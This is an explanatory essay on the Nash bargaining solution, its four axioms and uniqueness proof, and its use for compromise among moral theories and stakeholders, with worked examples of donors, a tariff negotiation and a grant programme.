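# The Nash Bargaining Solution as a Model of Compromise among Moral Theories and Stakeholders

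## What a bargaining problem is and what Nash's rule selects

The Nash bargaining solution is a rule for picking one option when two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement to make. For each option, it multiplies the parties' gains over having no agreement, then selects the option with the largest product. The mathematician John Nash published the rule in 1950 to answer the old economic question of how two people should divide the benefits of a trade. Philosophers have since applied it to a person torn between moral theories, and some AI researchers use it to model what people with conflicting values could agree an AI system should do.

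### A donor with two moral theories

Suppose a donor has money to give away but cannot decide which of two moral theories is true. She has a credence of 0.6 in theory T1, meaning she thinks it 60 per cent likely to be true, and a credence of 0.4 in theory T2. On T1, the best use of the money is project X, and money spent on project Y achieves nothing. On T2, Y is best and X achieves nothing. There is also a joint project, Z, which on either theory is a little more than half as good as the project that is best on that theory. If she reaches no decision, the money does no good on either theory.

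| Option | Utility on T1 | Utility on T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to X | 1 | 0 |
| Everything to Y | 0 | 1 |
| Joint project Z | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

The parties to this bargain are T1 and T2. In ordinary bargaining a party is a person or a group, such as a trade union, but here each party is a moral theory treated as if it could bargain. It may help to picture two advocates at a table, each of whom cares only about what is good according to one theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, call the talk of theories bargaining with one another metaphorical. The problem still has the same form as ordinary bargaining, because one option must be chosen and the parties' rankings of the options conflict.

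The numbers in the table are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from rankings of lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes depend on chance with known probabilities. The scale for T1 sets the utility of X at 1 and the utility of no agreement at 0. If a gamble with a 0.55 probability of X and a 0.45 probability of no agreement is exactly as good, on T1, as Z for certain, then the utility of Z is 0.55.

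In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) listed the conditions under which this works. A party must be able to compare any two prospects, and its preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C). For any prospect ranked between two others, some lottery over those two must be equally good. Replacing a prospect in a lottery with an equally good one must leave the lottery equally good. Under these conditions, the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

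The conditions do not fix the zero or the unit of the scale, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each 1, for X and for Y, marks only the top of its own theory's scale, so the two do not mean that X is as good on T1 as Y is on T2. Some moral theories have no such scale, for example one that ranks options in a circle or one that judges every gamble by its worst outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say they do not know how to include these theories in the bargain.

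Each option can be plotted as a point, with its utility on T1 on the horizontal axis and its utility on T2 on the vertical axis. Lotteries between options fill the space between these points. For example, a fair coin toss between X and Y is at (0.5, 0.5). The feasible set is every point the donor can reach by choosing an option or a lottery. Here it is the quadrilateral with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55) and (0, 1). The set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, because the donor can always toss a suitably weighted coin between two options.

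The Pareto frontier is the outer edge of this area, running from X to Z and then to Y. From any point on it, no move makes one party better off without making the other worse off. The fair coin toss is not on the frontier, since Z gives each party 0.55 instead of 0.5.

The disagreement point is the utility each party gets if there is no agreement, which is (0, 0) in this example. A party's gain from an option is its utility from that option minus its utility at the disagreement point. The donor's gains equal the utilities in her table only because the disagreement point is zero. An option that leaves any party below the disagreement point is excluded. The disagreement point also affects who does well among the remaining options, because a party with little to gain from a deal can hold out for better terms, as a worker with a second job offer can.

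### The Nash product

Nash's rule is to choose the feasible option x, among those that leave no party below the disagreement point, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

Here u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the two parties' utilities from x, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point. The quantity is called the Nash product, and it has one factor for each party. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies four conditions, or axioms, that he thought a reasonable solution should meet.

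Nash assumed two bargainers of equal skill, so his formula has no place for the donor's unequal credences. Later game theorists added one, in the form of an exponent for each party:

(u₁(x) − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂(x) − d₂)^w₂

This is the weighted Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the weights w₁ and w₂ equal to the agent's credences. If the parties are groups of people, the weights might be the groups' sizes.

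In the simplest version of the donor's problem, which leaves out Z, her options are X, Y and the lotteries between them. If p is the probability of X, the gain is p on T1 and 1 − p on T2. The unweighted product, p × (1 − p), is largest at p = 0.5, an even split. The weighted product, p^0.6 × (1 − p)^0.4, is about 0.500 at p = 0.5, 0.510 at p = 0.6 and 0.499 at p = 0.7, and it falls to zero at p = 1, where the gain on T2 is zero. Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), so the peak is exactly at p = 0.6.

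The donor should therefore give X a 60 per cent chance and Y a 40 per cent chance, matching her credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that the weighted rule gives each theory's favourite a probability equal to the credence in that theory whenever there are two theories with opposite favourites, only two options to mix, and a disagreement point that gives each theory the worst it could get from those options. Adding Z bends the frontier outwards and changes the answer.

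Most people take a 60/40 split to mean dividing the money, not holding a 60/40 lottery for all of it. But if the utility on each theory rises in proportion to the money spent, giving 60 per cent to X and 40 per cent to Y also yields utilities of (0.6, 0.4), so Nash's rule treats the two plans as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to this because they doubt that people who like to divide their donations would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where the whole sum goes.

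The choice of unit does not affect the result. Doubling every utility on T2 multiplies the weighted product of every option by the same factor, 2^0.4, so the same option still has the highest product. The disagreement point does have a large effect. If T1 would already get 0.3 and T2 nothing without an agreement, the weighted rule would give X a probability of 0.72.

In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine small, indivisible items between them and no money, and Nash lists what each item is worth to each man. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which have a larger sum but a smaller product, 56. Bill's and Jack's gains are measured on different scales, so 12 and 5 can't be compared to determine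 who got the better deal.

### One undecided person, or many people with one decision

Someone who is unsure which moral theory is true still has to act, and a simpler method than imagining a negotiation is "my favourite theory", which means acting on the theory with the highest credence. Under this rule, the donor would give everything to X. But the verdict depends on how she counts theories. If she counts T1 as two close variants with a credence of 0.3 each, T2 becomes the favourite and all the money goes to Y, although her moral outlook has not changed. The weighted Nash product avoids this problem as long as the variants agree about the options, because their two factors with exponents of 0.3 multiply to one factor with an exponent of 0.6.

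The most popular rule among philosophers who work on the problem is maximising expected choiceworthiness. It multiplies an option's value under each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and selects the option with the highest total. On the donor's table X scores 0.6, Z 0.55 and Y 0.4, so this rule also selects X.

That addition needs an intertheoretic comparison, meaning a common unit for the stakes of different moral theories. Doubling the utilities on T2 changes the scores to 0.8 for Y, 0.77 for Z and 0.6 for X, so the money moves from one project to the other because of a choice of scale. Philosophers disagree about whether a correct scale exists. If it does, a rule that ignores it discards information about how much is at stake. If there is no correct scale, expected choiceworthiness is undefined because the theories' utilities can't be added, and a rule that works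 without a common unit starts to look attractive.

The other attraction is compromise. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor with the same 60/40 credences who is deciding between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens. Each theory rates its own charity five times as good per dollar as the other. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she gives every dollar to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences, and they note that some large philanthropists already seem to give this way. An intuition about charity is modest evidence for a general theory of moral uncertainty, but it explains why people looked for a rule that can choose an option between the extremes.

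In the second setting, the parties are people. Nash had in mind an employer and a union, or two trading states. The donor's table would also fit a village with a common fund, where 60 residents want project X and 40 want project Y. The philosopher William MacAskill, whom Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, describes the task in both settings as finding the best compromise, either among people with competing preferences or among theories with competing recommendations.

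Moral theories are only partly like the villagers. Villagers can refuse to cooperate, so an agreement has to offer each side something, and there is usually a fact about what would happen without one. Moral theories can't refuse, so whoever applies the rule to moral uncertainty has to stipulate what "no agreement" would mean.

When the bargainers are people, the rule also connects with contractualism, the family of views on which the right principles are those that suitably placed parties would agree to. Contractualists disagree about what makes a party suitably placed, for example whether the parties know their own position in society. A bargaining rule can give such a view a definite answer about what the parties would agree to. But the rule takes the disagreement point as given, so it cannot show that the parties start from a fair position.

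### From barter to a parliament of theories

Nash asked in 1950 how much satisfaction two highly rational bargainers, equal in skill and fully informed about each other's tastes, should expect from a deal. He described the solution as representing the bargains they might accept as fair. Braithwaite (1955), *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, a published Cambridge lecture, used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours, a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist, who disturbed each other with their playing. Suppes (1958) explained in a review that Braithwaite's solution drew on Nash but more on Howard Raiffa, and that it added a common unit of utility, which Nash's rule does without. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the approach from people to moral theories in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, which proposed a parliament of theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt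 made that idea precise with the weighted Nash solution, in a paper drafted in 2019 and published in 2024.

Bostrom developed the moral parliament with his colleague Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain over issues and then vote, and the undecided person does what the parliament decides. Even a theory's few delegates can win on the issues most important to that theory by giving way on others. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

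Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with more than half the delegates would never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes always wins. In the donor's parliament, T1's 60 delegates would expect a utility of 0.6 from such a vote and T2's 40 delegates would expect 0.4. Both sides could do better by agreeing to a lottery such as an 80% chance of Z and a 20% chance of X, which would give T1 an expected utility of 0.64 and T2 0.44.

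Bostrom called this an under-determined metaphor, since he had not said how the delegates bargain. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, kept the voting and worked out a version of his procedure. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt dropped the voting and modelled the negotiation with the weighted Nash product, using credences as exponents instead of seat shares. In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged this approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the abstract of the paper as published in 2024, they call it an open question which of the two is better.

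## The four axioms and why they leave only one rule

Nash started from the four axioms, not the product, and worked out which rule satisfies them. A rule is a function F that takes a bargaining problem, made up of a feasible set S and a disagreement point d, and returns one point F(S, d) in S. It must return a point for every such problem, including ones nobody will ever face, and the proof below depends on this.

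S must be convex and bounded, and it must include its boundary. At least one point in S must give both parties more than they get at d, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain over. No other fact about the situation enters the problem, so every rule in this section gives the same answer for two negotiations with the same S and d, even if one is about wages and the other is about kidney transplants. Economists call this assumption welfarism, and Kıbrıs (2008) notes in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that it has been criticized.

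An axiom is a property that a rule may or may not have, and how to judge it depends on what the rule is for. If the rule is meant to predict what bargainers will do, an axiom is a claim about real negotiations that evidence could refute. If the rule is meant to guide an arbitrator, an axiom is a standard the arbitrator's decisions should meet. Kıbrıs attributes the predictive reading to Nash, although Nash also described his solution as a fair bargain. Moral theories don't hold real negotiations, so for them an axiom only makes sense as a standard.

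Axioms can also help parties who cannot talk to each other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents in distant parts of the universe who could all gain by cooperating but can never communicate. Treutlein argues that a rule based on plausible axioms could be a Schelling point for them, meaning an answer each agent chooses because it expects the others to choose it too.

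### Scale invariance

Changing the zero or the unit of a party's scale must not change which option the rule selects. Suppose we replace every point (u₁, u₂) in S with (a₁u₁ + b₁, a₂u₂ + b₂), where a₁ and a₂ are any positive numbers and b₁ and b₂ are any numbers, and we transform d in the same way. If the rule selected (x₁, x₂) in the old problem, it must select (a₁x₁ + b₁, a₂x₂ + b₂) in the new one.

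Kıbrıs illustrates the axioms with a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They bargain over t, the tariff the country will charge on EU goods, which can be anything from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, the EU's utility is 1 − t, the country's utility is t, and each gets 0 if the talks fail. Nash's rule selects a tariff of 1/2. Doubling the EU's utility to 2(1 − t) changes nothing about what the EU prefers, and Nash's rule still selects 1/2.

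A rule that equalises the two gains also selects 1/2 in the first version. In the second, it sets 2(1 − t) = t, so the tariff rises to 2/3. The country could then charge more just because the EU's utilities were written in different units, which scale invariance forbids.

Nash built the condition into the set-up of his paper rather than listing it among his numbered assumptions. He observed that a party's preferences do not fix the zero or unit of its utility function, so his graph of the problem was "only determined up to changes of scale". Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, listed it as a separate condition and remarked that this was more explicit than Nash had been.

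Scale invariance lets the rule find a compromise among moral theories without intertheoretic comparisons, but it would also prevent the rule from using a correct comparison if we had one. The main reason to doubt the axiom is that, when the parties are people, the rule cannot take into account that one of them needs the money far more than the other.

### Pareto optimality

Under Nash's version of the Pareto optimality axiom, the rule must not select x if S contains a point where both parties have more utility than at x. Kıbrıs uses a slightly stronger version, which also excludes x if some other point in S is better for one party and no worse for the other.

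Pareto optimality forbids the donor from the previous section to toss a fair coin between projects X and Y, because the joint project Z is better according to both theories, the only ones in which she has any credence. It is hard to think of a justification for passing over such an option.

It is less obvious that groups of people always reach the Pareto frontier, since strikes and failed talks leave both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. Nash supported the axiom by saying that each individual wants to get as much as possible out of the final bargain. Kıbrıs reports that most of the literature accepts the axiom as a description of negotiations, and cites Osborne and Rubinstein's *Bargaining and markets* (1990) for a criticism. The axiom is easier to defend as advice, because an arbitrator who could improve the deal for both sides has no obvious reason to refuse.

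### Symmetry

A feasible set is symmetric if it contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b). If S is symmetric and the two parties have the same utility at the disagreement point, the rule must give them equal utilities.

In the first version of the tariff example, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the two parties leaves the triangle unchanged. A tariff of 0.6 would give the EU 0.4 and the country 0.6. Symmetry rules out that result because nothing in S or d distinguishes the country from the EU. The solution must therefore be on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality requires it to be the outermost feasible point there, which is (1/2, 1/2).

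Nash said that this assumption "expresses equality of bargaining skill". For people, it means that an eloquent or stubborn party gets no advantage beyond what the feasible set and the disagreement point already reflect. It also means that a spokesman for a million people counts for as much as a spokesman for ten. For moral theories, the axiom is reasonable if the agent's credences in them are equal. The donor's credences are 0.6 and 0.4, so she needs a rule that violates symmetry, such as the weighted Nash solution.

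The three axioms so far solve any two-party problem in which the Pareto frontier is a straight line between the parties' best points and each party's best point leaves the other at its disagreement utility. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the frontier runs from (10, 0) to (0, 4). Dividing the first party's utilities by 10 and the second's by 4 turns this into the symmetric triangle, where the answer is (1/2, 1/2). Undoing the division gives (5, 2), so each party gets half the most it could have had.

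The game theorist Walter Trockel points out that several rival rules, including Nash's and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule described below, give the same solution to problems of this kind. They differ only when the frontier isn't straight, and each rule then needs its own fourth axiom. Trockel infers that any fairness peculiar to Nash's solution may be hidden in that fourth axiom.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

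Suppose two problems have the same disagreement point, and the feasible set S of one lies inside the feasible set T of the other. If the rule selects a point from T that is also in S, it must select the same point from S. Removing options that the rule did not select therefore must not change its selection. Kıbrıs calls this contraction independence, which is a better name than "independence of irrelevant alternatives" because the dispute is about whether the removed options are irrelevant.

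Suppose the two sides settle on a tariff of 1/2 and then learn that an existing treaty caps it at 1/2. The feasible set shrinks to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). The treaty still allows a tariff of 1/2, so the axiom requires them to keep it.

The EU's negotiator might object that a tariff of 1/2, which used to be halfway between the two sides' best outcomes, is now the best outcome the country could get. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would favor the EU here, because it gives the parties gains in proportion to the most each could have gained, which is now 1 for the EU and 1/2 for the country. The tariff would then be 1/3, with gains of 2/3 for the EU and 1/3 for the country. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite a similar objection from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who suggested that a party's "levels of aspiration" may matter. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the objection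 has about as much merit for moral theories as for people.

Nash's defence was that the parties could have reached the smaller problem by themselves. If they think a bargain is fair when everything in T is available, they should be willing to promise not to pursue any bargain outside S, as long as S includes that one. After that promise they face S, and they have no reason to change their minds. The argument is persuasive if the parties shrink the set voluntarily after agreeing on the answer, but weaker if a treaty or an accident shrinks it before they have agreed on anything.

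For moral theories, the least controversial cases involve options that are bad on every theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. He has four applications:

| Application | Utility if all sentient creatures count | Utility if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
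| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that harms humans and some animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Both theories rank the rat experiments below the cash transfers, so it seems clear that Abdullah should choose among the other three applications exactly as he would have if nobody had proposed the experiments. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this requirement independence of Pareto dominated alternatives. It is weaker than Nash's full axiom, and they find it compelling even if the full axiom is open to doubt.

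The axiom guarantees this result only if the disagreement point stays fixed. Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and sets the disagreement point at the worst outcome for each theory among the applications on his desk. Without the rat experiments, the disagreement point is (10, 0), and the disease project wins with gains of 5 and 9. With the rat experiments, it moves to (−50, 0). The cash transfers now win, because their gains of 60 and 10 have a product of 600, while the disease project's gains of 65 and 9 have a product of 585. Adding the terrible fourth application has changed the decision without Nash's rule violating the axiom. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take this as a reason to define the disagreement point in a way that ignores dominated options.

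The axiom's name causes confusion because Kenneth Arrow used it for a different condition in voting theory. For a fixed list of options, Arrow's condition requires a group's ranking of A against B to depend only on how its members rank A against B, whatever they think of a third option C. Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet this condition along with a few others that look modest. Nash's condition instead concerns choices from different lists of options when preferences stay the same. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that writers on voting and social choice usually call such conditions "contraction consistency".

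If we rank options by their Nash product and count the disagreement point as an option, Nash's rule satisfies Nash's independence condition but violates Arrow's. Suppose option A gives the parties utilities of (0.6, 0.3), option B gives them (0.4, 0.5), and disagreement gives them (0, 0). The products are 0.18 for A and 0.20 for B, so B ranks higher. If the first party then raises its utility for disagreement to 0.3, the products become 0.09 for A and 0.05 for B, so A ranks higher, although neither party has changed its mind about A or B.

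### The proof for two parties

Nash's rule satisfies all four axioms. Rescaling the utilities leaves the same option with the largest Nash product, as the previous section explained. If one option gives both parties more than another, its product is larger, so the rule never selects a point that Pareto optimality forbids. In a symmetric problem, if (a, b) has the largest product, then so does (b, a). Only one point can have the largest product, for a reason given shortly, so a and b must be equal. Finally, an option with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains it.

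No other rule satisfies all four axioms. To prove this, let F be any rule that satisfies them. We need to show that F selects the point with the largest Nash product in every bargaining problem.

Suppose a second donor has equal credence in two theories and is choosing among three projects. If she can't decide, her money will go to a default charity that does a little good according to both theories.

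| Option | Utility on T1 | Utility on T2 | Gain on T1 | Gain on T2 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Project B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Project C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| No agreement | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She can also choose lotteries between these options, but none has a larger product than B. For example, a fair coin toss between A and B has gains of 5 and 1.5 and a product of only 7.5.

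The first step requires exactly one point to have the largest product. At least one does because S is bounded and includes its edge, and only one does because S is convex. Suppose two points tied for the largest product, such as gains of (1, 4) and (4, 1), which both have a product of 4. The parties could toss a fair coin between them, which would give gains of (2.5, 2.5) and a product of 6.25. A coin toss gives a larger product than the tied points whenever the tie is above zero. Without lotteries, two points could tie for the largest product, and the rule would not always give a single answer.

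The first step is to shift and rescale the utilities. Call the point with the largest product n, and define new utilities for the two parties:

v₁ = (u₁ − d₁) / (n₁ − d₁)

v₂ = (u₂ − d₂) / (n₂ − d₂)

On the new scales, the disagreement point is at (0, 0) and n is at (1, 1). Neither denominator can be zero. Some feasible point gives both parties a gain, so the largest product of gains is above zero, and n, which attains it, must also give both parties a gain. For the donor, we subtract 2 from each T1 value and divide by 4, and subtract 1 from each T2 value and divide by 3. Project B moves to (1, 1), A to (1.5, 0) and C to about (0, 1.67).

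Scale invariance allows this step because it guarantees that F selects the same option before and after the change of scales. We can therefore find that option on the new scales, where the arithmetic is easier. The point (1, 1) still has the largest product, so no feasible point with non-negative utilities has a product above 1.

The second step is to show that no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. This step is pure geometry and uses none of the axioms, but it does need convexity. Suppose there were a feasible point (a, b) with a + b greater than 2. Since S is convex, it would also contain every point on the straight line from (1, 1) to (a, b). Move a small fraction e of the way along that line. The product of the utilities there is

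1 + e(a + b − 2) + e²(a − 1)(b − 1)

The second term is positive because a + b is more than 2. The third term might be negative, but it contains e squared, so it is smaller in magnitude than the second term when e is small enough. The product would then be greater than 1, which contradicts the first step.

For instance, suppose project A had been at (2.4, 0) on the new scales, with a product of zero. A lottery with a 10 per cent chance of A and a 90 per cent chance of B would be at (1.14, 0.9). Its product would be 1.026, which exceeds B's product of 1, so B would not have had the largest product. Without lotteries, that point would not be available, so B would still have the largest product with A at (2.4, 0), and the rest of the proof would fail.

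The third step is to put the feasible set inside a larger, symmetric one. Every feasible point is on or below the line v₁ + v₂ = 2. The triangle T with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains all of the donor's feasible points. If the feasible set included points below the disagreement point, we would need a bigger shape. Nash used a large square with one side along the line.

T is symmetric, and so is the disagreement point (0, 0). Symmetry therefore requires F to select a point on the diagonal of T, where the two utilities are equal. Pareto optimality excludes every point on the diagonal except its upper endpoint, (1, 1), so F must select (1, 1) from T. The donor cannot reach the corners of T at (2, 0) and (0, 2), but this doesn't matter, because F must select a point for every bargaining problem, and T is a bargaining problem.

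The fourth step returns to the donor's real options. Her feasible set lies inside T, has the same disagreement point, and contains (1, 1), the point that F selects from T. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore requires F to select (1, 1) from her set too.

The fifth step undoes the rescaling, again by scale invariance. The point (1, 1) on the new scales is n on the old ones, so F selects n, the point with the largest Nash product. For the donor, this is project B, with utilities of 6 and 4. Since F could have been any rule that satisfies the axioms, and the same steps work for any two-party problem, Nash's rule is the only one that satisfies them.

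The proof also works for larger groups, with a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent in place of the line v₁ + v₂ = 2. The axioms therefore also leave only one rule for a donor who is torn among several theories, if she gives them equal weight.

### What each axiom excludes

We need all four axioms to leave only one rule. For each axiom, at least one other rule violates it but satisfies the other three. The last column of this table shows the gains each rule would give the second donor's theories.

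| Axiom dropped | Another rule that becomes possible | Gains on T1 and T2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only the Nash bargaining solution remains | 4 and 3 |
| Scale invariance | Make the two gains equal and as large as possible | 3.33 and 3.33 |
| Scale invariance | Make the sum of the gains as large as possible | 4 and 3 |
| Pareto optimality | Always stay at the disagreement point | 0 and 0 |
| Symmetry | Weighted Nash solution, here with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2 | 4.8 and 1.8 |
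| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 3.75 and 3.13 |

Of the two rules that violate scale invariance, equal gains satisfies Nash's version of Pareto optimality if we assume that a party can always give up some of its utility, so that the feasible set has no gaps below its frontier. The other, the sum rule, needs a way to break ties, such as choosing the most equal of the tied options. In the donor's case, the sum rule happens to select the same project as Nash's rule. But if we triple every utility on T1, the gains from A add up to 18 and those from B to 15, so the sum rule selects A instead and leaves T2 with nothing.

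If no party ever ends up worse off than at the disagreement point, Pareto optimality is needed only to exclude the rule of always staying at that point. Roth proved that Nash's theorem still holds if we replace Pareto optimality with the requirement that both parties gain something from the agreement.

To follow Roth's argument, suppose a rule selected gains of (2, 1.5) for the donor's theories, exactly half of what project B would give them. Consider a second problem in which every gain is half as large. All of its points are in the original set, and it contains (2, 1.5), because halving B's gains gives that point. By independence, the rule must select (2, 1.5) again. But the second problem is the first with its scales halved, so by scale invariance the rule must select half of its original answer, (1, 0.75). It can't select both, so a rule that satisfies these two axioms can't select a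 point partway between no gains and an efficient outcome. Efficiency therefore follows from the other three axioms and the requirement that both parties gain something.

Dropping independence leaves room for many rules. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that the best known of these is the only rule that satisfies a different set of four axioms. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explain, this set replaces independence with monotonicity, a condition on how a party should fare when the feasible set expands in its favour. So singling out a rule with a list of axioms does little by itself to recommend the rule, because the axioms must also be more plausible than the alternatives.

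Trockel notes that a consistency condition, which Terje Lensberg introduced in 1988, can replace independence, so a person who dislikes independence can still reach Nash's rule. The condition compares problems with different numbers of parties, so it applies only if the rule covers groups of every size. Suppose three theories reach a compromise, and we then set aside the third theory with the utility it has been promised. If the first two theories bargain again over the options that keep that promise, they should end up with what they already had. Nash's rule meets this condition because the third theory's factor in the Nash product is now a constant, which has no effect on which option makes the product of the other two largest.

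Of the four axioms, symmetry matters most for moral uncertainty, because credences are rarely equal. Kıbrıs states that if we drop symmetry and keep the other axioms, only the weighted Nash solutions remain. The proof shows why. In the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), symmetry and Pareto optimality together required the point (0.5, 0.5). Without symmetry, a rule could select (0.6, 0.4) instead. The other axioms would then require it to select, in every other bargaining problem, the option that maximises the Nash product with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4.

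The axioms therefore require the first donor to use exponents, but they don't determine which ones. Using her credences is a further assumption, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make because unequal credences have to affect the result somehow. In *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Anbarci and Sun (2012) give a simpler set of axioms for the whole class of weighted solutions. Independence is still the central axiom, and the set doesn't determine the weights either.

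In a 1972 paper, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten studied bargainers who are unsure about each other's preferences. In their solution, each possible type of bargainer has its own factor in the product, with the probability of that type as its exponent. These probabilities closely resemble credences in moral theories, although Harsanyi and Selten had real bargainers in mind.

Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that unequal weights can arise from having different numbers of equally weighted bargainers. If three copies of one party and two copies of another bargain under the unweighted rule, they choose the option that maximises the first party's gain cubed times the second party's gain squared. The same option wins when the two parties bargain with exponents of 0.6 and 0.4. In the village where 60 residents want project X and 40 want project Y, giving every resident an equal place in the bargain produces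 these weights. Credences are harder to justify as weights in this way, because a theory with a credence of 0.6 is still one theory, and someone has to decide to count it as three copies against two.

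## Why the rule divides gains equally, and when it does not

Symmetry is the only one of Nash's axioms that requires equal gains, and it applies only when swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged. But the Nash product favours equal gains in every problem, because numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. If two parties have 10 units of gain to share, an even split has a product of 5 × 5 = 25, a split of 6 and 4 has 24, and a split of 9 and 1 has 9.

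If two parties divide 10 units of gain and one gets k units more than half, the product of their gains is (5 + k)(5 − k) = 25 − k². Small departures from equality therefore reduce the product very little. The rule ranks gains of 7 and 4 above gains of 5 and 5, since the extra unit in total outweighs the inequality. Gains of 40 and 0.5 rank below 5 and 5 because their product is only 20, although their total is about four times as large.

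The option with the largest Nash product also has the largest sum of the logarithms of the parties' gains, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. An extra unit therefore counts for more when it goes to a party that has gained less. It adds about 0.41 to the sum for a party that has gained 2, but only about 0.10 for a party that has gained 10. As a gain shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no benefit to one party can make up for leaving another with nothing.

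The rule in effect compares percentage changes in the parties' gains. At the solution for two equally weighted parties, no small change can raise one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Because percentages don't depend on units, the rule can favour even divisions without measuring both parties' gains on a common scale.

If the frontier is straight and each party's best option leaves the other at the disagreement point, each party gets a fraction of its largest possible gain exactly equal to its weight, where the weights add up to 1. The previous section showed this for equal weights, which give each party half. The donor's 60/40 calculation also works for unequal weights if the probability p is replaced by the fraction of its largest possible gain that the first party gets. For example, if the frontier runs from gains of (10, 0) to (0, 4) and the weights are 0.6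 and 0.4, the parties gain 6 and 1.6.

### A guaranteed minimum

Most frontiers bend outwards, so each party gets at least as large a fraction of its best gain as it would on a straight frontier. With n equally weighted parties, each gets at least 1/n of its best gain, meaning the most it could gain without leaving anyone below the disagreement point.

The Nash solution gives each of n parties at least 1/n of the largest gain it could get from any option that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. The proof uses the rescaled utilities from the uniqueness proof, where every party is at 0 at the disagreement point and at 1 at the Nash solution. For two parties, no feasible point was above the line v₁ + v₂ = 2, and the same argument limits the total for n parties to n. If an option leaves nobody below disagreement, every party has at least 0, so no party can have more than n. The Nash solution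 gives each party 1, which is therefore at least 1/n of its best. Rescaling multiplies all of a party's gains by the same number, so this fraction is the same on the original scale.

If the parties have unequal weights that add up to 1, the limit becomes w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≤ 1. If a feasible point exceeded this limit, a small step from the solution towards that point would raise the weighted sum of logarithms, because a small change in a number close to 1 changes its logarithm by almost the same amount. This is impossible, since the solution already maximizes that sum. The first party can therefore get at most 1/w₁ at any feasible point, so the 1 it gets from the solution is at least a fraction w₁ of its maximum.

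For example, the first donor has credences of 0.6 in T1 and 0.4 in T2. When the joint project Z is available, the weighted rule selects a lottery with a 1/9 chance of X and an 8/9 chance of Z, which has utilities of 0.6 on T1 and about 0.49 on T2. T1 gets exactly its guaranteed 60 per cent, so T2 gets the whole benefit of adding Z.

The guarantee depends on the parties being able to use lotteries. If the only two options had gains of (10, 1) and (2, 6), and no lottery between them were possible, the rule would select the second because its product is 12 instead of 10. The first party would get a fifth of its best gain. The guarantee also weakens as the number of parties grows. A theory with a credence of 0.01 is guaranteed only 1 per cent of its best gain.

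Economists usually state the guarantee as a comparison with a random dictator, a party drawn by lot to choose the outcome. The Nash solution is at least as good for everyone as this draw, a property known as midpoint domination. *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004) proves this under the assumption that parties can always trade some of one's gain for some of another's, and shows that the property can fail without that assumption. Suppose the options are gains of (2, 0), gains of (1, 1) and no agreement. The rule selects (1, 1), which gives the first party half of its best, as the guarantee requires. But the second party would also choose (1, 1), so a fair draw has expected gains of (1.5, 0.5), which is better for the first party.

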